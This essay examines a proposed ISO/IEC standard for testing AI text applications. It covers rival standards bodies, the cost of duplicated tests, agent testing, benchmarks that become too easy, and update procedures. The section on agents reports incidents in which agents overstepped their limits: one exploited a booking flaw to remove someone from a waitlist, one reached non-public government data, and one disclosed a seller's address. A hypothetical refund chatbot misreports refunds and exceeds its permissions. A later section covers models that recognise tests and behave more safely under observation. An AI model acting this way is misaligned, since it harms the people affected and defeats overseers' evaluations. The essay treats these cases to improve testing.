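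Critics object to who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of using safety as a pretext to form a "cartel". He wrote that the dispute is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, not whether AI needs rules. Gomez runs a competitor, but his concern is reasonable, since a company that helps define a "frontier model" can influence which of its rivals have to pay for tests. ISO is less open to this objection because its process gives each country a vote and requires a ballot, although the same large companies can afford to send experts to both.

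For now, the two projects differ in scope. The companies' body would deal with the most capable models before release, whereas Part 8 would also cover ordinary text applications, including the shop's. They would compete more directly if the new body's certified auditors began testing applications by its methods. Many buyers might then choose a method backed by well-known companies over an ISO standard.

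### Governments with wider ambitions

Singapore has also taken the issue to the UN, where its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Part 8 could supply some of those testing standards, but a new institution might write its own. The UN proposal is also far more ambitious than an ISO standard, because states could agree to be legally bound by AI rules, which ISO has no power to impose.

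TÜV-Verband, the association for Germany's technical inspection industry, has similar aims. Its *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for independent tests and an internationally binding safety framework. The association's members sell inspections, so they would gain from compulsory tests.

China also presents itself as a leader in writing AI standards and publicised its proposal for ISO/IEC 25568 as a world first. That project is in the same committee as Part 8, so China, like Singapore, is trying to shape the ISO and IEC system from within.

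China's domestic rules are much more prescriptive than Part 8 is likely to be. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for generative AI services, including a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% must be acceptable. A Chinese provider could follow an international document that sets objectives and still have to run this test in China.

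### One common method or several?

The practical argument for a common method is that it would save time. Many projects in Singapore's 2025 pilot took 50 to 100 hours. At that rate, a company selling one chatbot in five countries would need 250 to 500 hours if each country required its own full test, but 50 to 100 if all five accepted the same one. Large companies can spare the extra hours more easily than small ones, so duplicated tests also protect established firms from competition.

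Having several test methods can also make it easier for a supplier to hide a bad result if buyers don't see all the results. Suppose each of five schemes has an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe chatbot. A supplier that tries all five and advertises only its successes has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). If the buyer insists on seeing five passes, the chance that the unsafe chatbot gets through is only 0.03% (0.2⁵). Real schemes tend to miss some of the same faults, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

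If each scheme also has an independent 10% chance of failing a good chatbot, requiring a pass from all five would reject 41% of good chatbots.

One argument for variety is that nobody yet knows which testing method is best, and if everyone used the same one, everyone would share its mistakes. Singapore's pilot report and Starter Kit, for example, both contain the same wrong figure for detecting rare failures. Different places also have different needs. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the new centre aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and depend less on outside assessments. A test written elsewhere may well leave out the languages and scams that matter most to African businesses' customers.

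The best arrangement is probably for testers to describe and report their tests in a common way while using several competing sets of questions and attacks. MLCommons could keep its private benchmark, BSI its commercial service and each country its own language tests, and all would report the same details about prompts, evaluators and settings. The safety institutes' best practice document and NIST's guidance are already steps toward this for benchmarks. An objective-driven Part 8 would work better as a common reporting standard than as a single worldwide test.

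Even with a common report format, a supplier could still choose which reports to show. The shop could deal with that in its contract by asking for the reports from every outside test of the chatbot in the past year, including any it failed.

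## Can a standard keep up with systems that change every few months?

At the opening of the April 2026 plenary, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, warned that "the standards-setting process cannot afford to move at a glacial pace", Galvez reported. Choy Sauw Kook of EnterpriseSG argued that standards can no longer wait for markets to mature and "must evolve alongside emerging technologies". The AI Verify Foundation reported that speakers at the AI Assurance Exchange the next day also wanted testing methods to keep pace, as long as they stayed practical for different industries.

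Ng wanted a faster process and Choy wanted an earlier start, but these goals can conflict. A committee that starts early has to write rules for methods that nobody has used for long, and may then spend years rewriting them. Choy argues that early standards act as guardrails that let companies innovate with confidence. This is plausible for a start-up that doesn't know what evidence its customers will want, but a bad early standard could lead every company to use the same weak test.

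### Drafting time and release time

In an ISO planning chart that predates the 2026 rules, a committee on the 24-month track has about a year to draft a full International Standard. Translation, voting, dealing with comments and publication take up the second year. The 36-month track adds a year of drafting but doesn't shorten the later steps. Part 8 should need less time after drafting because a Technical Specification skips one of the ballots.

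Other projects in the series have taken longer than two years. Part 2 was published in November 2025. Its public ISO/IEC record gives no registration date, but lists 6 June 2022 as the date of the project's link to an older report on testing AI. If the project existed by then, it took more than three years and four months. Part 3 took about as long to reach its second final draft. Projects that slow would now risk automatic cancellation under the 36-month rule.

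Work on Part 2 probably began before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The published document's contents list has headings for data quality, AI models and systems built from experts' rules, but none for generative AI or agents.

The leading AI companies each release several models a year. A company that released one every three months would release eight during a 24-month standards project.

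That comparison exaggerates the problem. Many new models give better answers to the same kinds of prompt, and the shop can test them the same way as the old ones. A testing standard goes out of date when a change in the technology undermines an assumption behind its methods. By late 2026, some systems took actions as well as writing text, some fixed tests had become too easy, and some models showed signs of recognising when they were being tested.

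Under the 2026 ISO/IEC Directives, a committee has to cancel a project or turn it into another type of document if companies are likely to have adopted an alternative by the time the document appears. But time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the same method, does not count towards the project's time limit. The drafters of Part 8 could therefore check whether two testers who follow the draft get similar results without using up their 36 months, though users would have to wait longer for the document.

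### From answers to actions

Agents became a major topic just as the project was starting. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) recalled that agents had "barely crept into the conversation" at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. National bodies began voting on Part 8 the following month. That timing may explain why the proposal covers text-to-text systems and doesn't mention agents. IMDA still listed agents under future work in its January 2026 Starter Kit for text applications.

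On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a separate kit, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reported three incidents that Ng cited at the launch:

- An experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system.
- Another agent, asked to book a gym class in Australia, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist.
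- Meta's Muse agent gave out the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge.

The first incident happened in June, and at least three Singaporean MPs later asked how their own government was managing the risks of AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026).

A test of the final reply could easily have missed what happened at the gym. If the agent had told its user only that she had a place in the class, an evaluator reading that message would have found nothing wrong. In the Muse case, a text test could have caught the disclosure of the address only if the evaluator also read the agent's messages to other people.

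AsiaOne describes four steps in the kit: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The first three closely resemble the steps in IMDA's earlier kit. The main difference is what the tester examines. Chee lists the tools the agent used, the information it opened, the decisions it made, any unauthorised actions, whether it kept to its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked.

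Suppose the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, and a tester asks four times for a refund on an $80 pair of shoes. Each time the chatbot replies, "I've refunded $80 to your card."

| Run | What the log shows | Verdict from the reply alone | Verdict on the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checked the order, then refunded $80 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Checked the order but refunded nothing | Pass | Fail: the reply is false |
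| 3 | Opened another customer's order, then refunded $80 | Pass | Fail: it had no permission to open that order |
| 4 | Tried to refund $500, which the payment software blocked, then refunded $80 | Pass | Fail, although the safeguard worked |

The chatbot scores 100% if the tester sees only its replies. Checking the customer's card account would reveal the fault in the second run, but the tester needs the log to find the faults in the third and fourth. She should also record the fourth run as a success for the payment software, because the shop needs to know which of its safeguards work.

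Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, a task with 20 steps has an 18% chance of at least one.

Judging an agent's steps can be harder than judging a reply, since there may be several good ways to do a task. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends comparing an agent's tool calls with the exact intended sequence only if the workflow is fixed. An agent that chooses its own route could fail that comparison and still do the job well, so it is better to check milestones, such as whether the right file changed. The institute also advises testers to compare what an agent did with what it claims to have done.

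Setting up the test environment for an agent also takes more work. A chatbot tester can start with a list of prompts, but an agent tester also has to reproduce the agent's tools, memory and connections to other services, and isolate them from live systems so that a test refund doesn't move real money. Singapore AISI says that analysing logs reliably, at scale and on a limited budget, is an open problem, so a committee standardising agent testing today would have no settled method for an important part of it.

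Part 8 could still be useful because many organisations use simple chatbots, but there is little evidence on how long that will last. In AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*, an IBM speaker said that most of the company's clients in the region were keen on multi-step workflows and tool calls but were limiting autonomy "for now". This is one supplier's impression, and a chatbot that calls tools already does more than write text.

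A stronger defence is that agents also write to people. The shop's refund chatbot can still misstate the returns policy or insult a customer, and a tester could use Part 8 to check for both. But the defence fails if the supplier presents the result as a test of the whole agent. Part 8 could prevent this by requiring test reports to state whether the tester examined the system's actions.

SC 42 could also extend Part 8 to agents. Under the Directives, widening the scope requires a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and the extra material would probably delay the document. A separate part would leave Part 8 unchanged but take longer to finish. If a country proposed one in January 2027, a 12-week vote and a 24-month track would run until about April 2029.

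A Publicly Available Specification, a type of ISO/IEC document for urgent needs, would be quicker. It requires only a simple majority and one eight-week ballot, and the committee has to convert or withdraw it within six years. A committee can also adopt an outside organisation's published document this way, so IMDA's agent kit could in principle be a starting point. This type of document seems the best fit for testing agents, since the test methods are useful now but likely to change.

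IMDA went from its first kit to the one for agents in only nine months. It consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies, but it didn't need other countries to vote for the text. An international committee is slower but gets wider agreement. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the kit for agents as a first version, and IMDA plans to update it.

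### When a test becomes too easy

MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, became too easy for leading models in about four years. When researchers released it in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly. By 2024, leading models were close to 90%, and other researchers had published a harder version, MMLU-Pro. In its July 2026 guide, Singapore AISI gives MMLU-Pro, not MMLU, as an example of a standard benchmark.

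A standard that had required the MMLU benchmark in 2020 would have needed to replace it by 2024. But a rule requiring testers to report how they prompted the model would have been just as useful with the replacement. This supports the argument that methods age more slowly than test sets.

The same problem could affect the shop's 200 questions. Suppose its old chatbot fails 0.5% of the time and a new one fails 0.1% of the time. The old one has a 37% chance of getting every question right, and the new one has an 82% chance, so the test will often fail to show which is better. The shop would need about 2,900 questions per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so writing harder questions would probably take less work.

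An easy test still has some uses. If every recent version has passed all 200 questions and the next one fails 12, something has gone wrong. The shop also wants a perfect score on tests for serious failures, such as giving instructions for a crime, even if that score doesn't show which chatbot is best.

Part 8 is less exposed to this problem because the proposal favours objectives over numbers. It could outlast any particular benchmark by not naming one. However, a clause can also last for decades because it is too vague to rule anything out. For example, testers could always claim to have met a requirement to use "suitably difficult questions".

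A more demanding objective would require testers to show that their test can still detect failures. They could run it on an older chatbot with known faults, or on a copy of the current one with a few faults added. If the faulty version also gets full marks, the test is too easy. An auditor could check that testers had done this in 2027 or 2035 without a list of approved benchmarks.

The shop's own questions will need replacing from time to time, but the shop can do that without waiting for ISO.

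### Systems that recognise a test

Some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested. For example, a model's written reasoning may include a remark that the scenario looks like a test. Developers have reported such signs in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and test results.

Signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that it behaves differently as a result. Some failures would also happen whether or not it recognised the test. If the shop has loaded last year's returns policy, for example, its chatbot will give the wrong deadline. Recognition matters more for behaviour that can vary with the situation, such as refusing a dangerous request or keeping within permissions.

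Suppose the shop's chatbot replies unsafely to 5% of hostile messages, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test prompts, the tester will measure a failure rate of about 2%.

Benchmarking and red teaming both rely on a system behaving in a test much as it does in use. When it doesn't, the problem is harder to address than tests being too easy, because it affects the method as well as the questions. A standard that ignored this problem could become outdated even if it named no benchmarks and set no numbers.

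One partial remedy is to send the chatbot the same requests in two forms, first as obvious test questions and then as ordinary customer messages. If it refuses more often in the first form, the tester has a reason to distrust the score. If there is no difference, the model may still have recognised both as tests. Past customer messages with the personal details replaced are probably harder to recognise than invented ones.

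Agents are harder to test realistically. Isolating the test environment protects real customers, but it may also reveal that the agent is being tested, since a shop with six invented customers and no other orders doesn't look like a working business. Singapore AISI recommends an environment that reflects real production conditions, but each extra detail takes time and money.

The best available answer is to check how the system performs in real use. After the launch, the shop's staff could read a random sample of real conversations each month and compare the failure rate with the test result. Singapore AISI considers monitoring after deployment essential, partly because users' habits and the system's connections to other software change. The shop would have to protect its customers' privacy, and it would learn about some failures only after they had affected someone.

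Part 8 could require testers to report any signs that a model recognised it was being tested, and to explain how realistic their prompts were. It could also recommend comparing the test results later with the model's behaviour in real use. These measures would remain relevant as models changed, though they would not guarantee that a test predicts behaviour.

### Can the committee update it in time?

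Technical Specifications do not automatically get an early review. Under the Directives, the committee chooses a year as each document's "stability date" and expects to leave the text unchanged until the end of that year. The maximum period for a first edition is five years for both Technical Specifications and International Standards.

If Part 8 came out in September 2027, its stability date could be as late as the end of 2032. A revision that started then and took the full 36 months might not appear until 2036. If the committee instead confirmed the text without changes, the next stability date could be up to 12 years later, when guidance written for testing 2027 chatbots might have little practical use.

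These are the longest periods the rules allow, and SC 42 can choose shorter ones. It could set a stability date of 2029, bring a later date forward or start a revision whenever it thinks one is necessary. Early review is therefore a good reason for confidence in Part 8 only if the committee commits to it. The stability date must appear on the cover of the final ballot draft, so national bodies will see the committee's choice before they vote.

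The quicker procedures are too limited to keep the document current. A group of experts can answer a request for clarification within four weeks of accepting it, but can't change any requirement. Corrections can fix mistakes but can't update information that has gone out of date. Amendments can change the content, but a third one would require a new edition.

The Directives let a committee use a maintenance agency or publish a standard as a database when material needs frequent changes. Part 8 could keep testers' duties in the main document and put example attacks in a database that experts update more often. It could also cite other documents without a date, which in ISO/IEC practice means the latest edition applies. A new edition of 23282 would then update the parts of Part 8 that depend on it.

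Frequent updates would make results harder to compare over time. Two laboratories could follow Part 8 but use different lists of attacks because one tested in March and the other in October. Their reports would need to give the date or edition of everything they used. Otherwise, a buyer could mistake a change in the test for a change in the chatbot.
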